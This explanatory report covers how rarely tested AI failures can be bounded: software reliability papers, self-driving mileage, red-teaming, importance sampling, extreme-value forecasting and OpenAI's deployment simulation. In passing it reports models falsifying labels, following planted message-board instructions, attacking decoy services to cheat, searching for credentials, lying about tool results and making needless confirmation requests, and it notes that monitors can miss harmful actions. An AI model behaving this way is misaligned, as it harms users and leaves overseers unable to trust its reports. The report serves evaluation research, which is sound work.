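Engineers had to draw conclusions from a limited number of tests long before AI developers did. Two papers from 1993 explained why testing cannot establish that software meets aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours.

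In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight. Engineers testing a single copy would wait an average of about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, to see it fail. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

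Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also examined whether programmers could reduce testing by fixing each bug as they find it and extrapolating from the falling failure rate. In one program from an earlier experiment, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation target, and finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years.

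Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain why progress slows in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. In one command and control system, testing time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. Testers find the most frequent faults first, so each later fix removes a rarer one. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Progress should slow in the same way for an AI developer that trains away each failure its tests reveal. The count also has to start again after each fix, because the fix may introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much damage a bad fix can do. Retraining an AI model can also change its behavior on tasks unrelated to the fix.

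Combining safeguards doesn't avoid the need for testing either. Suppose a model takes a harmful action in one task in 1,000, and a monitor misses one harmful action in 1,000. The developer can multiply the two and claim a rate of one in a million only if the monitor misses real harmful actions no more often than the ones used to test it. Butler and Finelli raised a similar objection to systems that run several separately written versions of a program and take a vote. They cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program each processed a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. To be sure that two safeguards rarely fail together, the developer has to test them together, which again takes millions of tasks.

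Butler and Finelli make one exception, for systems that receive inputs slowly but that engineers can test quickly. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that handles one input a day would need only 1.3 years of testing to meet the same target. AI agents partly fit this description, because a developer can run thousands of copies at once, but so can its customers. A test that could establish a bound of 1 in 10 million would need 30 million tasks, as many as the service with a million tasks a day would handle in a month.

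Computing has become cheaper, and Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accepted that simulation had made much longer tests feasible since their first paper. They added that the main doubt is then whether engineers can trust the simulation and the "test oracle", which decides whether each result is correct. An AI grader is a test oracle in this sense.

Littlewood and Strigini also disagreed with two groups of engineers. One group thought that nobody should demand failure probabilities for software, because calculating them wastes resources and invites self-delusion. The other defended certifying aircraft software without such figures because they are difficult to establish. Littlewood and Strigini replied that a calculation is useful even if it shows limited grounds for confidence, and that the achievable bound depends on the system, the evidence and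 the budget. Their reply supports requiring developers to state their uncertainty. A developer that can only establish a bound of 1 in 18,000 can publish that, and a hospital that needs 1 in 10 million will know that the evidence falls short.

### Self-driving cars before and after release

Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they are as safe as human drivers. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher, a driverless fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death. That would take 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. If some deaths occurred and the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, demonstrating the improvement would take about 11 billion miles, or 500 years. Injuries are much more common, at 77 reported per 100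 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the fleet's injury rate was no higher than that of human drivers.

In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, an online discussion among engineers, one participant accepted the arithmetic but asked why the fleet should have only 100 cars. If 100,000 cars drove for an hour a day, 250 days a year, they would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years, enough to measure the death rate to within 20%. Evidence does build up faster with a larger fleet, but a company with 100,000 cars on public roads has effectively already released them.

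Waymo's taxis had driven 271 million miles without a driver by September 2026, according to Loupia (2026) in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*. That is close to RAND's 275 million, but it took years of commercial service to reach.

Waymo could draw conclusions about common harms much sooner. In Atlanta, it found a statistically significant 86% reduction in crashes that caused injuries after 5.4 million miles. Human drivers would have had only about 1.2 crashes with serious or fatal injuries over the same distance. Cars no safer than human drivers would therefore have had none about 30% of the time, so the absence of such crashes would have been weak evidence that Waymo's cars were less likely to have them.

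Waymo's way of publishing its results would suit AI developers. Waymo shows crash rates per million miles with 95% intervals, and its charts leave out cities where it has driven too few miles for a comparison. Even with enough miles, the results may not hold elsewhere, because the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance, according to analysts cited by Quartz (2026). OpenAI's coding tasks have the same limitation, since they came only from its own staff.

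### Adding earlier evidence

The rule of three uses only the test results, but a developer may also have years of records from similar models. Bayesian statistics offers a way to use this earlier evidence. The analyst starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution that describes what someone believed about the rate before the test, and updates it with the results.

If the prior treats all rates as equally likely, the upper bound is almost the same as under the rule of three. Littlewood and Strigini showed that, with this prior, a system that has run for some time without failure has an even chance of running for the same time again without one. Astra would therefore have an even chance of completing another 54,218 tasks without a severity 4 flag. The illustrative service would complete that many tasks in 78 minutes. Littlewood and Strigini call this prior "rather unrealistic", and most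 people would find the result too pessimistic.

A more informative prior gives a much tighter bound. Suppose the previous model had completed a million monitored tasks without a severity 4 flag. If the developer counts those tasks in full, it has 1,054,218 clean tasks, and the bound falls from 1 in 18,000 to about 1 in 350,000. If it counts each old task as a tenth of a new one, the bound is about 1 in 51,000. The choice of weight therefore changes the bound by up to a factor of twenty. When the old tasks count in full, the new test hardly affects the bound, because the old tasks alone would have given about 1 in 330,000.

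In a starker example from Littlewood and Strigini, an engineer tests a system for 1,000 hours without a failure and wants to conclude that it has an even chance of running for a million hours without one. In the most favorable case they present, the engineer must have believed before the test that this chance was about 46%.

How much weight an earlier model's record deserves depends on how similar that model is to the new one, and Littlewood and Strigini found no convincing measure of similarity between software products. Even with similar products, a good track record helps less than one might expect. They calculate that someone who starts with no opinion about a development method should, after n successes in a row, put the chance that the next product succeeds at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten safe releases, that is 11/12, which leaves about an 8% chance that the eleventh will not be safe.

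Successive AI models can differ a great deal. GPT-5.6 Sol falsified labels in 36 of Apollo's 100 runs, while Astra's rate was 17 in 10,000, so an estimate based on Sol's record would have made Astra look worse than it was. A newer model can also be worse than its predecessor in some respects. In the coding simulation, Astra received more flags than its predecessor for searching for credentials, though fewer overall.

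Developers have an incentive to choose a prior that lowers the estimated rate. A rule could allow Bayesian forecasts but require the developer to publish the bound from the new test alone alongside the bound that uses earlier evidence, and to explain how much weight it gave that evidence. Deployers could then use the lower figure if they trust the comparison with the old model, or the higher one if they want to be more cautious.

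### Why red-teaming gives no frequency

Red-teamers look for inputs that are likely to cause failures, so they can find a failure in an afternoon that random sampling might need millions of tasks to find. For the same reason, their success rate does not indicate how often the failure happens in ordinary use.

Some of OpenAI's tests are examples of this selection. In one, a browsing agent could reach a simulated message board that contained instructions to disclose private information or approve illicit access. OpenAI designed and repeatedly revised the test to elicit misbehavior. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions in 52% of runs and Astra in none. The comparison between the models is informative, but the 52% partly reflects how long OpenAI kept revising the test. In another test, OpenAI chose the hardest hacking exercises and planted decoy services that offered a way to cheat. GPT-5.6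 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the decoys in 55.4% of runs at maximum reasoning effort, and Astra in none. OpenAI warns that even Astra's zero is limited evidence about other tasks, because the test had only two planted services and unusually difficult exercises.

Red-teaming effort also has no natural unit. Apollo had three days with Astra, and its work could be measured in days, staff hours, prompts or computing time, but a failure rate per day would mean little to a deployer. Prompts are the easiest to count, but the rule of three requires independent trials, and a skilled attacker learns from each refusal, so the tenth attempt isn't independent of the first nine. Ten thousand failed attempts don't establish a bound of 3 in 10,000 if they were all variations on one bad idea, because the next attacker may have a better one.

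A system card that lists 40 successful attacks may describe a safer model than one that lists four, if the first developer hired better attackers. The count can also be out of date by the time of release, because developers try to fix what red teams find. OpenAI retested Astra against jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing. A retest like this can show that the old attacks no longer work, but not how many others would.

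A single confirmed failure still disproves a claim that a model never fails in that way. It also gives the developer something specific to look for. If a red team finds that an agent deletes files when two folders have nearly identical names, the developer can search its records for tasks with such folders and measure how common they are.

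## Estimating events too rare to appear in testing

Counting failures stops being practical when they occur in around one in a million tasks. For some kinds of failure, developers can estimate smaller probabilities by using information that a count leaves out, such as how likely the model was to give each answer and how close it came to failing when it behaved well.

This line of work began at the Alignment Research Center with *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024), which is about estimating the probability of an output too rare to find by random sampling. Wu and Hilton compared two methods on small language models. One searches for inputs that trigger the output, and the other extrapolates from the model's internal calculations. Both gave better estimates than random sampling, and the search method did better than extrapolation.

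Their models always gave the most likely output, so all the randomness came from the inputs. Commercial chatbots usually choose each word partly at random, so the same question can get a refusal one day and a harmful answer the next. A chatbot's rate of harmful answers is therefore an average over both the questions people ask and the answers it might give to each.

### Asking the same question 10,000 times

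Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five small open models 313 harmful requests from a public benchmark, without any jailbreaks. When Meta's Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, choosing the most likely word at every step, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them. It gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests when it answered each one 10,000 times with some randomness. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

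These figures are shares of requests, not of answers. A request with a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting a harmful answer has a 63% chance of getting at least one in 10,000 tries, so the 74% is roughly the share of requests to which Llama gives a harmful answer at least once in 10,000 tries. Most people who ask such a question once will get a refusal, but a popular service might receive it millions of times.

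Testing with one answer per request can also hide differences between models. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each failed on 1.6% of requests in the single-answer test, but after 10,000 answers per request, Llama had failed on 74.0% of them and Qwen on 63.9%.

A test of this size needs a very accurate grader. If the grader wrongly flagged one refusal in 10,000, about 63% of requests would appear to have a harmful answer even if the model never gave one. Olmo appeared to give a harmful answer to 17.9% of requests, so the grader wrongly flagged at most about 2 in 100,000 of its answers, assuming false alarms were equally likely on every request. The test is also expensive because it requires 3.13 million answers per model.

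### Importance sampling

Angell and colleagues reduced the number of answers they needed with *importance sampling*, a standard statistical method for rare events. It works in four steps:

1. Make a version of the model that is more prone to the harm. Researchers call this the *proposal model*.
2. Sample answers from the proposal model and have a grader mark the harmful ones.
3. For each harmful answer, calculate how likely the real model would have been to give exactly that answer, and divide by how likely the proposal model was to give it. The result is the answer's *weight*.
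4. Add up the weights of the harmful answers and divide by the total number of samples.

As a formula:

estimated rate = (1/k) × Σ h × p/q

Here k is the number of samples, h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for any other, p is the answer's probability under the real model, and q is its probability under the proposal model.

Suppose the proposal model gives harmful answers in 500 of 1,000 samples, and each of those answers is 5,000 times less likely under the real model. Each has a weight of 1/5,000, so the weights add up to 0.1. Dividing by 1,000 gives an estimated rate of 1 in 10,000. The developer would need about five million samples from the real model to see 500 harmful answers.

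If all the weights were equal, about 96 samples would be enough to get within 20% of the true rate, compared with 960,000 by counting. In practice, the weights vary a great deal because an answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of all its words. If the two models' probabilities differ by 5% on each word, the difference can compound to a factor of about 17,000 over 200 words.

Much of the work therefore goes into choosing the proposal model. Angell and colleagues compared Llama's internal activations on harmful and harmless requests to find a direction associated with refusing, then partly removed it from the model. To stop the weights from varying too much, they could blend the modified model with the original, or let the original take over after the first few words. The resulting estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples but required 10 to 20 times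 fewer samples. With this method, 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000, whereas 500 ordinary samples would contain no harmful answers about 95% of the time.

With a twentyfold reduction, a developer would need to run 1.5 million tasks without a harmful action instead of 30 million, which is still a lot of testing. The method also requires access to the model's internals, both to make the proposal model and to calculate the weights. Developers have that access but outside testers often don't, so a regulator would need the developer's cooperation to check such an estimate.

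Importance sampling is correct on average, but a single estimate can be badly wrong if the proposal model rarely fails in one of the ways the real model does. Suppose the real model can give away dangerous information by stating it directly or by putting it in a story. Each has a probability of 1 in 10,000, so the true rate is 2 in 10,000. The proposal model states the information directly in half its answers but puts it in a story only once in 100,000 answers. A developer that takes 1,000 samples will see no story 99% of the time and estimate a rate of about 1 in 10,000, half the true figure. The other 1% of the time, a story usually appears once, with a weight of 10, and the estimate jumps to about 1 in 100.

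Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) call this problem under-coverage in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*. Developers can check whether a few samples carry most of the weight, which is usually a warning sign. But the 99% of tests without a story will pass this check, because it can only use the answers that appeared.

### Extrapolating from the worst queries

An accurate estimate for one query is a poor guide to the next, even if the two mean the same thing. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to get around refusals. For a request asking for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, they estimated that Llama-3.1-8B had about a 1 in 8 million chance of giving a harmful answer to the original wording and a 28% chance for the worst rewording. A sample of 10,000 answers is too small to check the lower figure,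 but ordinary sampling confirmed that the wordings with the highest estimates quickly produced harmful answers.

A developer therefore needs to know how the risk varies across queries, including queries riskier than any in its test set. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, by a team mostly from Anthropic, describes a way to estimate this. The team defines a query's *elicitation probability* as the chance that the model's answer shows a given behavior. Even a query that has never produced a harmful answer has an elicitation probability. It may be one in a million or one in a hundred, and predictions about larger numbers of queries depend on which it is.

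The method converts each elicitation probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large values, suggests that the highest scores will often follow a simple pattern:

ln(share of queries above a score) ≈ a × score + b

The team estimates a and b by fitting a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test set, then extends the line to find the score that only, say, one query in 100,000 would exceed.

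A straight line means that the exponent of the original probability shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose a developer tests 1,000 queries and finds that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If the pattern continues, it will be about 2.7 for one query in 10,000 and 1.8 for one in 100,000. The developer would then expect the worst of 100,000 queries to produce a harmful answer about once in 60 tries, though the worst query in the test did so only once in 10,000.

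Small errors in the test can grow when the developer extends the line. If the worst test query had an elicitation probability of 1 in 3,200 instead of 1 in 10,000, the same calculation would give 1 in 16 instead of 1 in 60. The real method is more stable because it uses ten points, not two as in this example, but the team still found that forecasts were sensitive to which queries the test set included.

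To measure the method's accuracy, the team generated 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. It based its forecasts on 100 to 1,000 of these queries and compared the forecasts with results for up to 90,000 others. In some tests, it simulated up to 500,000 queries. It also ran smaller tests on other behaviors. The table gives the average errors on a logarithmic scale, so a factor of 10 could mean a forecast was ten times too high or too low.

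| What the team forecast | Behavior | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the worst query | Giving one specific sentence of dangerous instructions | Factor of 50 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output, from 1,000 test queries | Giving one specific sentence of dangerous instructions | Factor of 20 |
| Share of queries above a set elicitation probability | Giving a key word from the instructions | Factor of 6 to 7 |
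| Elicitation probability of the worst query | Giving any useful instructions | Factor of 1.5 |
| Elicitation probability of the worst system prompt | Choosing a misaligned action in a multiple-choice question | Factor of 1.15 |

The errors in the last two rows are small partly because the probabilities were large. If the true probability is 60%, a forecast can be too high by at most a factor of 1.7.

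For the worst query and the specific sentence, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of 10 of the true value. Since the average error was a factor of 50, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of about 3,000 or more on average. The share within a factor of 10 rose to 86% when the team used 900 queries to predict the result for 90,000. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

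Forecasts this rough are good enough for some decisions, since a deployer could usually use them to tell whether a failure happens once in a thousand tasks or once in ten million. They would be less useful to the firm that expects five deletions a year at $20,000 each and is considering a $30,000 backup system. If the forecast could be off by a factor of ten either way, the expected annual loss would be anywhere from $10,000 to $1 million, and the firm couldn't tell whether the backup was worth buying.

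The tests also covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of queries. For a developer that tests 1,000 queries, that range ends at a million, which a large service can receive in a day. The team expects the method to work over longer ranges but did not test this, because that would have required generating millions or billions of queries.

### When the test set lacks the dangerous inputs

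In *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) explain mathematically why this kind of forecast is usually too high and when it will be too low. They split the error into several parts. The first comes from fitting a line to a handful of ranked scores. Its size relative to the spread of the scores depends only on how many scores the developer uses and how far the developer extrapolates. For almost any choice a developer would make, this part raises the forecast, which is safer than lowering it. That fits the Anthropic team's results, where about two-thirds of forecasts were too high.

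The size of the overestimate also depends on whether the true pattern is curved. The overestimate will be larger if very high scores are rarer than the straight line implies, and smaller if they are more common.

The danger arises when a rare type of input has a high failure rate and is missing from the test set. In one of Schwarzer and Niekum's experiments, a program had to reach a goal on a grid while avoiding traps. Only about 1.5 layouts in 1,000 had densely packed traps. A test set would contain 0.15 of these on average, and a deployment set about three. The test set would therefore have an 86% chance of containing none, while the deployment set would have about a 95% chance of containing at least one. If the developer fits a line only to results from the easy layouts, the line will not reflect the failure rate on the hard ones.

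The same thing happened with a language model. Schwarzer and Niekum gave Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, a secret password and told it never to reveal the password. Most test prompts were ordinary attempts to extract the password, but a few were strings of text that an algorithm had optimized to make the model reveal it. In one illustrative case, the forecast for the worst prompt corresponded to a 35% chance of a leak, but the true chance was 93%.

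Testing more queries helps, but slowly. If a random sample of 1,000 queries contains no examples of some type, then by the rule of three, that type probably makes up less than 0.3% of all queries. For a service with a million queries a day, that could still be close to 3,000 a day. A developer that suspects a type of input is dangerous can do much better by testing it separately and estimating how common it is, but this only works for types the developer has thought of.

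Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its failures are easier to forecast. In their first attempts, training often made a model more predictable by making it fail more. They solved this by blocking any change that would increase the risk on an individual task. Training then reduced the squared forecast error in the password game about sixtyfold and made leaks much rarer. Both experiments used small models and artificial mixtures of inputs, so it isn't clear how well the method would work on a commercial model. A law could recreate the problem seen in the first attempts, because a developer penalized only for inaccurate forecasts has little reason to prefer a model that rarely fails to one that fails at a steady, predictable rate.

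Schwarzer and Niekum analyzed real chatbot conversations and found that the pattern of extreme scores varied widely with the behavior measured and the sample size. A correction that works for toxic language may therefore be wrong for another kind of harm, so a developer would have to check the accuracy of its forecasts separately for each harm.

### Newer methods and their tests

Several groups proposed alternatives in 2026. Yang and colleagues keep importance sampling but train the proposal model for each event, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original. Their method needs no starting examples of the harm, which helps when the harm is too rare to find, but it needs a measurable signal that tends to rise as the model gets closer to the event. For an agent that gains extra permissions and then deletes data, the signal could be the probability of issuing a delete command.

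For events with probabilities between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, Yang and colleagues report that their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, counting the computation used for training. On the smaller of their two models, an estimate from 128 samples was typically within a factor of about 16 of the true value in 95% of runs. However, the events were appearances of particular words or word fragments in the model's output. The researchers chose them because they could calculate the true probabilities precisely by another method. Estimating the probability of a one-in-a-billion event to within about 10% by ordinary sampling would take around 100 billion answers.

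Other methods break a rare event into more common steps instead of using a proposal model. Suppose one answer in 100 begins by agreeing to a harmful request, and one in 100 of those goes on to give dangerous details. A developer would need about 10,000 complete answers to see one failure. It could instead collect some answers that begin by agreeing, generate many continuations from each beginning, and multiply the two estimated probabilities.

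*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) estimates the rate of rare harmful answers by pausing a batch of answers at regular points, copying those that look likely to become harmful and dropping some of the rest. Each answer is weighted to correct for the copying. The paper tests the method on a small story-writing model that produced a toxic story about once in 80,000 attempts from a given opening. With the best settings, the average of 40 runs was within about 4% of the reference value, but the standard deviation between runs was larger than the estimate itself, so a developer that ran the method once could easily be off by a factor of two or more. The method was only about twice as efficient as ordinary sampling.

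Liu and colleagues also ran the method from Angell and colleagues on the same task. Ordinary sampling would have given less variable results with the same number of samples. So the 10- to 20-fold saving Angell and colleagues found doesn't hold for every model and behavior.

The method from Liu and colleagues takes all its samples from the real model, so a developer can reuse them if the definition of harm changes, which is likely if regulators revise their categories. In one test, the researchers widened their definition of a toxic story, which raised the true rate from about 4 to 29 in 100,000. Their estimates from the old samples were off by 1% to 14%, depending on the settings. The method of Angell and colleagues gave an estimate that was 58% too low, because its proposal model had concentrated on stories that met the old definition.

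Pernice and Aranguri blend Qwen 3 4B, in varying proportions, with a copy that has lost its tendency to refuse. The rate of harmful answers falls in a roughly regular way as the share of the original rises, so the original's own rate can be estimated by extending the trend. For example, if the rate is 10% when the original makes up 60% of the blend, 1% at 70% and 0.1% at 80%, it should be about 1 in 100,000 for the original alone. The method needed up to 30 times fewer answers than ordinary sampling to predict which harmful requests the original would comply with at least once in 100,000 attempts. This tests how well the method separates riskier requests from safer ones, which it could do well even if its estimated rates were wrong.

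*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compares a new method with Wu and Hilton's. On the rarest events, Wu and Hilton's importance sampling often found no triggering input and gave an estimate of zero. Their extrapolation method avoided zeros but tended to overestimate. The new method had less bias, though its errors varied more across events. It did best overall when Parulekar and Liu penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, while extrapolation did best when they penalized underestimates much more heavily. A regulator that cares most about missed dangers might therefore prefer a method that is less accurate overall.

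The last of these approaches comes from statistical physics. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) repeatedly cut off a text at a random point, had the model write a new ending, and kept or rejected it using a rule that favors unusual results. They used this method to study how often a model that writes children's stories produces text that is very hard to read. When Yang and colleagues tried the method on events with probabilities below about 1 in 100,000, they found none.

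| Source | Models | Events | Rarest events with a reference value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | Five small open models | Harmful answers | About 1 in 10,000 |
| Pernice and Aranguri | Qwen 3 4B | Compliance with harmful requests | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Liu and colleagues | A small story-writing model | Toxic stories | About 1 in 80,000 |
| Yang and colleagues | GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2 | Particular words in the output | 1 in a billion |
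| Parulekar and Liu | Models with one to four layers | A particular next word | 1 in a billion |

Researchers have checked estimates of 1 in 1 billion only on small models, and only for the appearance of particular words. For outputs that a person would call harmful, they have checked estimates only down to about 1 in 100,000, a rate that a developer with enough money can also measure by counting such outputs. The newer methods can make these measurements cheaper. But a developer that used one to claim a harm rate of 1 in 100 million would be relying on an extrapolation that nobody has tested for harmful outputs.

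### What the methods do not supply

All of these methods need someone to specify the inputs. The Anthropic team assumed that test queries and deployment queries come from the same source. Angell and colleagues made the same assumption when they used 30% of their reworded requests to predict the risk from the other 70%. They split the requests at random, so rewordings of the same request could appear in both groups. Real users change what they ask as models improve, and attackers change their methods when a model refuses. The rate of misuse can rise without any change in the model if someone automates an attack, and it could rise overnight if a post about a wording that gets harmful answers becomes popular. Records of past conversations can help a developer estimate the current mix of queries, but not predict such a post.

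The methods also depend on the grader, and importance sampling can magnify a grader's mistakes. Take the earlier example, in which the proposal model gives harmful answers half the time and refuses the other half. The real model refuses almost always, so each refusal is about twice as likely under the real model and has a weight of about 2. If the grader wrongly flags one refusal among the 1,000 samples, that mistake adds 2/1,000 to the estimate, which is 20 times the true rate of 1 in 10,000. People can catch such false alarms by reading the flagged answers with the highest weights, but misses are harder to deal with. Angell and colleagues note that a sufficiently capable misaligned model might produce harmful behavior that evades detection.

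Finally, the developer has to know what kind of failure it is looking for. Removing a model's tendency to refuse makes it more likely to comply with harmful requests, but there is no reason to expect this to make an agent more likely to delete the wrong database. To test for that failure, the developer would need a proposal model prone to careless deletions, and Schwarzer and Niekum point out that building a good one generally requires the knowledge of failures that the developer is trying to gain. The developer would also have to run the agent where the deletions could do no damage.

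Angell and colleagues tested only single answers from models that do not reason before responding. They describe how to extend their method to longer exchanges by adding a simulated user, but haven't tried it. The method is also harder to apply to agents because they may write many thousands of words and commands in one task. The weight is a product over all of them, so it could vary far more than it does for a short answer. A developer would therefore still have to rely mainly on counting unauthorized deletions in realistic tasks.

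## Forecasting rates from past conversations and checking them after release

Developers with popular products have a large supply of realistic test cases in people's past conversations with earlier models. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI used such conversations to forecast rates of misbehavior, then compared the forecasts with the rates after release. This comparison directly tests whether developers can estimate rates in advance with known accuracy.

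### Replaying old conversations

Their method, *deployment simulation*, has five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search these replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody was tracking, and add any that matter to the list of categories.
4. Fix the grader's instructions, count the flagged replies in each category and record the rates as the forecast.
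5. After release, run the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compare the two rates.

If the grader flags 25 of 100,000 simulated replies as hateful, the forecast is 25 per 100,000. The sample contains difficult requests in their usual proportion, so this figure needs no conversion, unlike a failure rate on hard test cases.

The simulation covers only one reply per conversation, so it misses how the conversation might change if a user responded differently to the new model. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in early experiments and saw no meaningful improvement.

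The last step compares the forecast with the grader's count, which may differ from the true rate. If the grader misses half the harmful replies both before and after release, a forecast of 10 and a measured rate of 10 will match even though the true rate is 20.

### What the study covered

The main test was on GPT-5.4 Thinking, from March 2026, with forecasts in 20 categories. Eleven were kinds of harmful content, such as hate, extremism and encouraging users to depend on the model emotionally. The other nine were mostly kinds of dishonesty, such as inventing facts or misreporting a tool's results. Williams and colleagues also made forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 after the fact, to see how well the method would have done. In total they used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, about 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4.

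The conversations came only from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. OpenAI left out its own employees, ChatGPT Enterprise customers, its coding agent Codex, and other companies' software that calls its models. It also left out temporary chats and conversations with attached files. The results therefore describe a large part of consumer chat. A bank that runs its own chatbot on an OpenAI model can't assume that the chatbot would have the same rates, or that a forecast for it would be as accurate.

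### Predicting the direction of change

A forecast can be useful even if it predicts only whether a harm will become more or less common. In 13 cases, the measured rate of a type of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes. OpenAI's existing test, which uses real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, correctly predicted the direction of 7.

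The two methods gave different predictions in five cases, and the simulation was right in all five. Three of these concerned extremism, where the older test found no failures in any model and so predicted no change. Excluding extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the older test in 7 of 10, so the simulation's advantage is smaller than in the headline percentages.

Before release, a developer also has only the simulation's prediction of which changes will be large. By the paper's figures, the simulated rate of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in about 12 cases, and the measured rate moved in the same direction in 10 of them, which is still a good record. When Williams and colleagues counted every change in these categories, however small, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 20 of 27 cases and the older test in 16.

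### Predicting the rate itself

The table gives some of the rates for GPT-5.4 and its predecessor, GPT-5.2, per 100,000 replies.

| Behavior | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventing facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
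| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

The rate of lying about tools more than tripled, and the simulation's forecast came within 5% of the new figure. The worst of the 20 forecasts was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had run a search. The simulation predicted that this would become rarer, but it became three times as common, and the forecast was too low by a factor of 21. This deception is fairly minor, but if a forecast of unauthorized deletions were too low by the same factor, the firm that expects five a year would get about a hundred.

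Most errors were much smaller. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median error across all forecasts was a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate were 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or about 7. For GPT-5.4, 15 of the 20 forecasts were within a factor of two. But the nine largest errors were all underestimates, which are more dangerous than overestimates in a safety forecast.

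Across the three releases, forecasts and measured rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Almost any sensible forecast would correlate well, because some kinds of misbehavior are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the assumption that the model would behave like GPT-5.2. The median error is about 1.5-fold for both.

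Williams and colleagues tested this comparison formally and found no evidence that the simulation was better overall (p = 0.66). It had a smaller error than the assumption of no change in 11 of 20 categories. These included 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but only three of the other nine. A developer that publishes last year's rates as this year's forecast will therefore look accurate until rates change, which is when customers most need a forecast.

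Past errors could help correct new forecasts. The simulation forecast a harassment rate of 37.6 for GPT-5.2, about a third below the measured rate of 56.0. Scaling up the GPT-5.4 forecast by the same ratio would have raised it from 36.5 to about 54, much closer to the measured 63.4. Based on the paper's figures for nine categories of disallowed content, this correction would have reduced the median error for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 but slightly increased it for GPT-5.1. A developer would need results from more releases to know whether the correction is worth making.

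### How to score a forecast

The formal test used a logarithmic score, which is lower when the forecast makes the observed count less surprising. If the grader flags K of N replies and the forecast rate is p, then

score = −[K × ln p + (N − K) × ln(1 − p)] ÷ N

The expected score is lowest when p is the true rate, so a developer that wants a good score has no reason to state a higher or lower rate than it believes. Statisticians call such scores *proper*.

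This score gives more weight to common behaviors. The extremism forecast was off by a factor of 3.5 and the forecast for invented facts by a factor of 2.5, but the penalty for invented facts was about 40 times as large because that behavior was 70 times as common. With invented facts excluded, the simulation would have had a better average score than the assumption of no change, but there is no good reason to exclude them.

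A ratio of the forecast to the outcome treats rare and common behaviors alike and is easier for a customer to understand. But it doesn't work if either rate is zero, so Williams and colleagues added half a case to every count before calculating ratios. Neither measure accounts for severity. A regulator that worries more about extremist propaganda than invented facts would have to choose its own weights, and should announce them before anyone sees the outcomes.

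### Forecasts made before and after release

Williams and colleagues registered their first GPT-5.4 forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the model's release. They made the simulation more realistic and registered revised forecasts on April 20, before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. The published accuracy figures for GPT-5.4 come from the revised forecasts. The team couldn't have adjusted these to fit the results, but they came too late for customers deciding in March whether to adopt the model.

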